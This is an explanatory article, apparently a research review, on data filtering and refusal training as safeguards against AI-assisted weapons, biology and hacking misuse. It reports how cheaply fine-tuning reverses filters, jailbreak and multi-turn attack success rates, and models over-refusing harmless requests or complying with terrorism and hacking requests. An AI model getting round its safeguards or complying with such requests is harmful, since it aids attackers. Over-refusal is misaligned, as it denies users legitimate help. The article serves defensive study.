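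The researchers also tested whether false beliefs would protect a model better than ignorance. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the stand-in documents with errors, and mixed the results into the annealing text. In one version the errors were subtle enough to fool a non-expert, and in the other they were crude. This may have slowed relearning slightly. But training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the exam, which was unexpected because the biology in them was wrong. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models didn't learn a consistent set of false beliefs.

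### What Anthropic's 33 percent measures

Anthropic reported a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on an equal amount of text with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. They report that filtering cut performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent relative to chance.

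The scores were 33.7 percent without the filter and 30.8 percent with it, each give or take 0.4. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would average 25 percent. The unfiltered model was thus 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33 percent

Subtracting the chance score is right, because no filter could be expected to push a model below 25%, but it makes a drop of about three percentage points sound large. If each model guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in 100 without guessing, and the filtered model about 8.

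The drop is well outside the margin of error, so the filter had an effect. Its effect on a strong model is harder to predict, because this one did poorly on the subject even without filtering. A model that scored 85 percent might also lose a third of its margin over chance, or 20 points, or it might lose almost nothing because it had learned the same facts from several sources.

At the chosen filtering threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or school-type chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the hazardous text. The mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

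The researchers' trouble with classifiers may be more instructive than their main result. They tested several on labelled examples using the F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier, a large model working from written instructions, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller one that scored 0.94. When they added the better classifier as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

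Chen and colleagues had no real labelled documents, so they compared the classifiers on AI-written ones. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from these documents for the comparison to be reliable. If so, a developer can't judge a filter by how well it sorts AI-written examples, and has to take the expensive step of training a model on the filtered data to see whether the filter works.

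O'Brien and colleagues got a much bigger effect, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. They deleted more than 8 percent of all documents to remove one subject, while the Anthropic team covered four kinds of weapon and chose a threshold that did no measurable damage elsewhere. Companies seldom publish enough to explain such differences. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, said in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) that companies keep pretraining secret to protect their competitive position and because of copyright risks. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered the data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but not how much it removed. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that this filter was ineffective.

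### Deleting words instead of documents

Filtering by whole document is imprecise. If a long article on farming contains one sentence about a disease, the developer must either discard the article or keep the sentence. Keeping it can matter because models can learn even from scattered passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on.

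In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to mark individual tokens and tried two ways of handling them. In the first, the model still reads the marked tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the second, which they call removal, the model is not trained to predict the marked tokens either, and it sees a blank placeholder in their place.

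Their models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any dangerous capability, so the researchers used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. This resembles the real problem because the unwanted subject is closely related to one worth keeping, but medical text is common on the web and hazardous weapons text is rare. When a subject is rare, a filter has fewer documents to catch, but each one it misses is a larger share of the text from which the model can learn that subject.

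For the same loss of medical ability, models lost less ability in biology when the researchers filtered individual tokens than when they deleted whole documents. After filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. They answered everyday health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

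The most widely noted result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" from token removal in the 1.8-billion-weight models, compared with about 30-fold from document filtering. Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match it. After a full training run with token removal, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

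The 7,000-fold figure is less secure than the 30-fold figure, which lies within the range of computing the researchers tested. They increased the training text in step with model size, so computing grew roughly with the square of the size, and their largest run used some 870 times as much as their smallest. A 7,000-fold reduction falls below that range, so the figure appears to rest on extending the trend to models smaller than any they trained.

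The researchers ran a separate test of how hard the filter is to undo, which the 7,000 figure does not measure. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as reversing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much as reversing unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for deleting documents, although the two teams compared filtering against different methods and measured recovery differently.

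One worry about filtering is that a model might need to know about a danger to decline to discuss it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models with token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The models with document filtering did worse, refusing harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones.

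The researchers' explanation is that a filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. This would also explain why the filtered models could separate medicine from everything else but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer would probably have trouble getting a filtered model to refuse questions on one removed subject while attempting those on another.

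Filtering depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some of the data, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold partly compensated, because it removed nearly all the medical text and left enough other text for a large model to learn from, but it also reduced performance in every area.

### When the model can read or reason its way back

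Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but anyone can still supply that knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. The suppression method prevented this, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But none of the defences, alone or together, worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and provided the summaries.

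One reply to this objection, made in 2025, was that if a search tool can find the information for the model, it can find it for the person directly, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats what is on a page, but less so for a model that reads many papers, identifies conflicts between them and works out what to do next. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models did far better than novices who had only the internet. The trial can't separate the effect of the models' stored knowledge from that of their reasoning, but access to the documents was plainly less useful than access to a model.

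Models have also become better at finding things out for themselves. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, published in October 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a test in which the company's new model built a simulator of a walking human. The model ran experiments, diagnosed failures and revised its approach over 167 rounds, until a figure that had collapsed within seconds walked for 11.2 seconds. Little of this work was recall, and the more of a model's usefulness comes from such work, the less a developer achieves by controlling what the model remembers.

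A model might also reconstruct the filtered information from the remaining text, without searching for it. Casper and colleagues note that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered clues in their training data, and they leave open whether dangerous capabilities could emerge from text that a filter has approved. This concern is stronger for knowledge that follows from general principles than for the results of particular experiments, which even a very clever reader could not deduce from textbooks. Filtering should therefore stay effective longest for experimental results, provided that the model can't look them up.

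Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging because both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, at least within the range they tested. They warn that this trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. There is a hint of this in their fine-tuning results, where larger models needed less text to recover, relative to the computing used to pretrain them.

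The public experiments cannot settle whether filters weaken as models improve. The largest models tested had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. A trend measured below 2 billion weights is weak evidence for any prediction about a model that large. The case that filters weaken seems stronger for models that can search and experiment, because filtering has already failed in small models with those abilities, and better reasoning can only make the failure worse.

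For a closed model, the ability to use information in the prompt can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of the removed material only for trusted users, such as vetted scientists. Rathi and Radford similarly propose giving trusted users a fully capable version, which the developer could make fairly efficiently by training the filtered model further on the missing text. They also argue that a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer must do so at length, which gives the company's monitoring system more to detect.

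### The price of teaching it back

Someone with a model's weights can reverse the filtering by training the model on the missing subject, and the computing is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly 70 to 100 dollars if each chip rents for two to three dollars an hour. The attack recovered only part of the missing knowledge, and the model was small. Fine-tuning a model with trillions of weights would cost far more, though still a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

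O'Brien and colleagues argue that the bottleneck for an attacker is good training text rather than the price of computing. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand, they observe, since the skill and equipment are the same. Making the WMDP exams and their accompanying documents cost more than 200,000 dollars, so they infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly hazardous text should be even harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

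This is a fair point about an amateur, but the estimate is imprecise. The $200,000 paid for exam questions on several subjects as well as the biology documents. An attacker doesn't need exam questions and may get by with a rougher collection of documents. How much rougher is unknown, and the researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the result.

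Filtering an open-weight model's training data delays people more than it stops them, and how much it delays them depends on who they are. It could be enough to stop someone who has never trained a model and wants an answer this evening, but it would hardly slow a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and documents.

### Toxicity and hacking

Filtering has worked less well against offensive or abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data and then taught the models to behave safely. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain to behave harmfully.

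They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensity. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that misses those documents doesn't learn it. Insults take no special knowledge, so a model can assemble one from words it learned in harmless contexts, and a model that has seen few insults may be worse at recognising them. This fits Rathi and Radford's result on refusals, because filtering leaves a model unfamiliar with medical vocabulary but not with the vocabulary of abuse. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and the comparison rests on a few small models. The breadth of the filtered subject also seems to matter. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on entire fields of science or engineering and has not produced durable safeguards when aimed at narrower scientific topics.

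Hacking requires precise technical knowledge, which should be suited to filtering, but that knowledge overlaps heavily with skills that developers want models to keep. Repairing a security hole requires understanding the same code as exploiting it. Until recently, there was almost no public evidence on whether a filter could separate hacking knowledge from those skills.

While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI noticed that the model's ability to break into software kept rising, although nobody had set out to train it for attacks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced the rise to security material in the general mid-training text and security exercises among the post-training tasks. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

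Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without the filtering. The test gave each model the source code of programs with recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel, and counted how many it could break into within three attempts. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released, filtered model on 81.0 percent, so the failure rate doubled. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model was still better at this than its predecessor.

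This comparison is unusual because it involves a leading model, and it measured performance on a practical task, whereas the biology experiments relied on exams. However, it is a limited test of filtering because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of an existing model, Kimi K3, and presumably retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Filtering from the start might achieve more, but it might not, because a model that can write and debug operating-system code already has most of what an attacker needs.

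Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It didn't aim to make the model harmless. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, a drop of 9.5 points may be enough. But the companies behind those closed models can watch for attacks and shut accounts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offers the weights for download, and anyone who has them can train the model on the kind of security exercises the company left out.

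## Filtering viral data from biological sequence models

Some AI models learn from proteins or DNA instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings. Genome language models learn in a similar way from DNA, which has four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that one of them, Evo 2, learned by predicting the next letter in a sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

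Scientists use biological sequence models, which don't answer questions in English, for tasks such as proposing new sequences and estimating whether a mutation would damage a protein. Vaccine designers want such estimates for viruses, but someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might want them too.

The best-known models of this kind, including Evo 2 and Meta's protein model ESM-2, have open weights. Universities develop most biology models, many are small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers, and scientists want the weights so they can fine-tune models on the molecules they study. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 recent models, including 253 fine-tuned versions of earlier models, 58 of which are based on ESM-2. However, only about 23 percent of the models on the list have downloadable weights.

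Once a model's weights are public, no deployer can monitor how people use it, so a cautious developer has to act before release. The Arc Institute, which led Evo 2's development, excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. Few developers take such precautions. Excluding the leading general-purpose language models, Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 1.4 percent of the models it examined, and only about a third of those filtered their training data.

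A filter is easier to define for biological sequences than for text, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can remove viral sequences by label, without needing a classifier to guess which ones are hazardous.

### Training the same protein model with and without viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of such a filter. The team, many of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, trained 23 models from scratch using the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on the full set of about 49.5 million protein sequences and the others on sets with some viral proteins removed. Each filtered model therefore had an unfiltered counterpart with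 the same size, design and amount of training.

The filters were nested, so each one removed everything that the narrower ones did.

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

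The researchers trained the largest models only on the full set and with the two broadest filters.

The researchers gave the models three tests. In the first, the models did their training task, filling in hidden amino acids, on proteins they had not seen. In the second, the models predicted the effects of mutations, and the researchers compared each model's ranking of the mutations with a ranking based on laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins work. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. This test used 217 sets of measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. In the third, the models predicted which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein despite being far apart in the chain.

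At 3 billion weights, removing all viral sequences from the training data lowered the average mutation score on viral proteins by 0.124. The drop was 0.068 at 650 million weights, and smaller models showed no statistically significant effect. Filtering removed most of the improvement that came with model size on viral proteins, but almost none of it on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, while the score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

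Results on the other tests were similar. The 650-million-weight model trained with the broadest filter typically gave the correct hidden amino acid in a viral protein a probability about 15 percent lower than its twin did. On non-viral proteins, the difference was less than 1 percent at every model size. On the folding test, removing all viruses from the training data lowered the largest model's score on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, while its score on other proteins rose slightly.

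Broader filters worked better, but with steeply diminishing returns. For the model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on the model's ability to fill in viral proteins.

Filtering had more effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford found with medical text. This was because the unfiltered models improved faster with size, not because the filtered models got worse. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, which makes differences between sizes less certain. They also stopped at 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening, so longer training would probably have made the filter look more effective.

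In biology, the models used in filtering experiments are much closer in size to the leading models than they are in text. Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, a newer model from the ESM family, has 6 billion weights, only twice as many as the largest model in this experiment. Evo 2, however, has 40 billion.

### One family of viruses

The score fell by 0.124 on average, but the drop varied widely between viruses. It averaged 0.342 on the six of 31 sets of viral measurements that came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses account for about half of the total drop, and they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any drop. The score for the family that includes influenza fell by 0.018. When the task was filling in hidden amino acids, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the loss among the families with enough test sequences to judge.

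The likely reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and a filter can only prevent learning that would otherwise have happened. ESM-2 models are fairly poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models, so the effect might be larger and more even across viruses in a model that learned them well.

The researchers separately tested proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and found that most of the filter's effect on the fill-in test was on human viruses that are not on those lists. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much the filter limits a model's usefulness for the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts.

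It also measures only capability. Maiwald and colleagues observed no misuse, and they point out that no benchmark yet connects a change in these scores to a change in biological risk. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that a misuser can tolerate many more failures than a vaccine maker can, so a model that is usually wrong but occasionally right could be more worrying than its average score suggests.

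### Reversing the filter for less than 80 dollars

The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and counted a model as recovered once its average score matched that of its unfiltered counterpart. Models of every size recovered on both tests for which the researchers report this, filling in amino acids and predicting mutations, though scores on some individual sets of viral measurements stayed below the unfiltered model's. Recovery cost $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model.

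That price comes from a short calculation. The number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which here are single amino acids. The longest fine-tuning run used about 1.31 billion tokens, so for 3 billion weights:

6 × 3 billion × 1.31 billion ≈ 24 billion billion operations

The researchers assumed that an H100, a widely used AI chip, would achieve 34 percent of its maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the run takes about 20 hours and costs 79 dollars at their assumed rental price of 4 dollars an hour. The lower figure comes from an earlier point in the same run, when the model had not quite recovered. The researchers tested the largest model at only four points, so they know that it recovered somewhere between these two. Recovering the mutation score alone cost less, about 16 to 23 dollars by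 the same conversion.

On these assumptions, training the 3-billion-weight model from scratch would cost roughly 19,000 dollars, so undoing the filter took at most about 0.4 percent of the original computing. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a filtered language model took a similar amount of computing but recovered only part of the missing knowledge.

Recovery became more expensive as models grew. The 3-billion-weight model is nearly five times the size of the next one down and cost about three to six times as much to restore. If the cost kept rising at that rate, restoring a model ten times larger would cost between a few hundred dollars and a little over a thousand. Two sizes are a weak basis for this projection, but only a far larger model or a much steeper trend would put the price out of an individual's reach.

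The estimate covers only computing. It leaves out failed attempts and the labour of finding and preparing the sequences, and it assumes that the person has the data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Maiwald and colleagues defend leaving out the cost of the data by arguing that most of the relevant sequences are already public. Leaving out skill is a more serious omission, though perhaps it is becoming less so. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that someone without expertise in biology used an AI coding tool to reverse Evo 2's filter in a weekend.

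### What an unfiltered twin reveals

The developers of ESM3-open, a later protein model with 1.4 billion weights, removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, including viral proteins and proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also deleted 14 percent of the keywords that users could give the model as instructions, because these were associated with viruses or toxins. They trained an unfiltered version as well. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average mutation score on viral proteins was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it. On other proteins, it was 0.46 without the filter and 0.45 with it. The drop of 0.11 on viral proteins is close to the drop in the ESM-2 experiment, which makes both results more believable.

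The filter had much less effect on ESM3-open's ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In the larger ESM-2 models, the filter likewise harmed predictions of how well a viral protein functions more than predictions of whether it is stable. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can probably learn much about the shapes of viral proteins from the proteins of other organisms, and a filter that removes only viral data cannot prevent that.

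The evidence on Evo 2 is harder to interpret. Brixi and colleagues found that the model was poor at predicting the DNA of eukaryotic viruses, that its predictions about human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and that the human viral proteins it tried to generate were effectively random. They concluded that excluding these viruses from the training data had worked as intended. They may well be right, but they judged only the filtered model, and a model can do badly on viruses for other reasons. Viral sequences are unusually varied, and even unfiltered models tend to perform poorly on them.

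The ESM3-open figures show how large an error this could cause. The filtered model scored 0.17 on viral proteins and 0.45 on others. If its developers had never trained the unfiltered twin, they might have credited the filter with the whole gap of 0.28. The twin scored 0.28 on viral proteins and 0.46 on others, so the filter accounts for 0.11 of the filtered model's gap. The remaining 0.17 is about as large as the twin's own gap of 0.18.

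Without an unfiltered twin for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability an attacker has recovered either. Black and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, then tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. A model that gave equal probability to each of the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4. The released model's median was 3.83, and fine-tuning lowered it to 3.55.

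Some of that improvement may have come from extra training of any kind. To check, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria, and this control reached 3.73. The difference between 3.73 and 3.55 was not statistically significant with only 12 test genomes. On a benchmark about mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19, which was not in any of the models' training data, the model fine-tuned on human viruses scored about 0.59. The released model and the control did no better than chance, which is 0.5, and a specialised program scored 0.8.

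So fine-tuning probably restored some of the lost capability. How much depends on the perplexity an unfiltered Evo 2 would have had on those 12 viruses. If it would have been 3.5, the attack recovered nearly everything, but if it would have been 2.5, the attack recovered little. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) describes a separate attack on Evo 2 that took less than an hour on one H100. This is strong evidence that changing the model takes little compute, but estimating the compute needed for full recovery requires knowing how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would perform.

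### When the missing data are public

The ESM-2 experiment shows that a filter can work as intended and still be easy to reverse. The sequences it removed remained in public databases, already labelled by organism. O'Brien and colleagues' argument that an attacker's main difficulty is assembling good training text is weak when the attacker can download the missing data.

Developers could instead restrict access to the models, though this would to some extent disadvantage laboratories that depend on open weights. The other option is to restrict the data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed rules that would treat a small subset of biological data somewhat like sensitive health records and leave most biological data open.

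Maiwald and colleagues found some support for restricting access to viral data. When they removed only certain virus families from the training data, the models got worse at those families and changed little on the rest. This suggests that a model cannot easily learn about one family from the others, so someone without the data for a restricted family would have trouble teaching it to a model. The protection would be incomplete, because fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of the filtered model's mutation score on viral ones. Restrictions would also come too late for sequences people have already copied, so they would be most useful for data not yet published.

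## Training models to refuse

Refusal training, unlike data filtering, leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. But developers can train a model to refuse during post-training, without repeating the expensive first phase of training, and most companies that offer chatbots to the public do this.

### Examples, rewards and the line between requests

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage method. The company writes a policy for each kind of sensitive request, such as those about privacy or illegal activity. A model receives a request together with the policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and writes an answer. A second model discards answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains its new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy text removed from the requests, so the new model has to learn the rules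 instead of looking them up.

In the second stage, the model answers many requests, an automated grader scores each answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In ordinary refusal training, the model scores well if it refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones.

A model often has only the wording of a request to judge by. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way, for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered in full when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked bluntly how to do it, even though both versions asked for the same information.

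Such requests are "dual-use", meaning people may have good or bad reasons for making them. Most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, and a model that can only comply or refuse will handle many of them badly. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a newer method that grades the answer instead of the request. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. For example, if full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores 0.5 and 1, the rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation.

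Neither method removes what the model knows. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared successive versions of one model, OLMo-32B, on questions about culture. Refusals rose with each stage of post-training, but the answers the model still gave did not become less accurate. This could partly be because the model declined the questions it would have got wrong. Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, provide more direct evidence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the forbidden information that the institute's jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

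### The same model with different safety training

To isolate the effect of refusal training, researchers need versions of the same model with and without it, and developers seldom publish both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the released model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of clearly harmful requests. The model's developer has not disclosed how it trained the model for safety, so outsiders can't tell why it complied so often.

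The closest thing to a comparison of models with and without refusal training is a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, which its director, Adam Hadley, describes in CTC Sentinel (2026). The organisation asked 27 models for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses, of which 57 percent were full refusals. Outsiders had removed the refusal training from two of the models, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Refusal training therefore seems to greatly reduce compliance with plain requests. The comparison is rough, because the 57 percent covers many different models and removing refusals can change a model in other ways.

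Better-controlled experiments compare one kind of safety training with another. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compared two methods using the same training prompts and found that, on average, 4.5 percent of responses were harmful with one and 11.5 percent with the other. OpenAI trained two models that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or, under a newer method, to give the safest useful answer. Human reviewers judged the models' responses to 2,000 ChatGPT requests, chosen with a focus on illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote them. They rated 90 percent of responses safe with the newer method and 87 percent with refusal training. The newer method also produced a third fewer clearly unsafe responses.

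OpenAI also had an automated grader score the two models on about 9,000 requests. The newer method did better on dual-use requests but slightly worse on openly malicious ones about illegal activity. OpenAI was testing its own method, although the human reviewers were outsiders who used their own judgement of what was safe.

### How much released models differ

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them a generation or more old, and used two other AI models to judge the responses. The table gives results for five of the tested models on a test that includes harmless requests that look risky.

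| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe responses about a hundred times as often as Llama-3-8B. Models from the same developer tended to behave alike across sizes and generations, which suggests that a company's approach to safety training matters more than the size of its models. This evidence is weak because each family had only a few generations to compare. The two judges agreed closely about which harmless requests a model had refused but often disagreed about which responses were harmful, so the last column is less certain than the middle one.

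In tests, chatbots also differ widely in how often they help with violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots by posing as would-be attackers. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, eight helped in more than half of their responses, including Perplexity in 100 percent and Meta AI in 97 percent. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

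In Hadley's pilot, models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user announced a harmful aim, and with 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same thing. Responses also varied by topic, with models refusing about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complying with roughly two thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Hadley concludes that developers trained models to refuse the kinds of requests they expected.

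The percentages from these three tests are not comparable. Each test used its own prompts and its own definition of a harmful response, and the chatbots were finished products that may have had filters as well as refusal training.

### Government tests

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the three answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

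A later Chinese open-weight model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test with 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without openly malicious wording. According to NIST, Kimi K3, which British and American government testers examined together, also attempted such attacks. Someone who knows enough about hacking to describe the job in technical terms may never be refused.

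GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added, and the Chinese models as a person would run them at home, with no added filters. The comparison reflects what users would encounter, but some of the difference may come from the filters, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2's refusal training was worse.

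### What happens when the user persists

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every plainly worded request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three attacks, which took 15 to 150 minutes of effort and got harmful answers 98 to 100 percent of the time. Somebody had already posted the quickest attack on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model.

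Developers can make attacks much harder. The British institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the effort required varies. Getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes, while getting past those of another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat, and the institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a time of 10 minutes for harmful content outside biology and says that open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

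*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000.

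The strongest results can't be attributed to refusal training alone, because the best-defended models also have filters and monitors, and none of these tests measured how much each layer contributed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which appears to rely mainly on trained refusals, was jailbroken in minutes. This suggests that refusal training alone does little to stop someone willing to spend a few hours trying to get around it.

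An attack's success can also depend on how many messages it uses. In tests by Cisco, single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 percent of the time, while attacks that continued over a conversation succeeded 24.68 percent of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10 to 73.35 percent. Some models resisted attacks over a conversation better than single-message attacks, so neither test can replace the other.

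The software around a model can also undo the effect of its refusal training. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on its own and inside two programs that let a model use chemistry tools. Under the same automated attack, the model explicitly refused 80 percent of harmful requests on its own, but only 6 and 8 percent inside the two programs. Harmful successes rose from 2 percent to 60 percent in both programs.

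### When a refusal rate misleads

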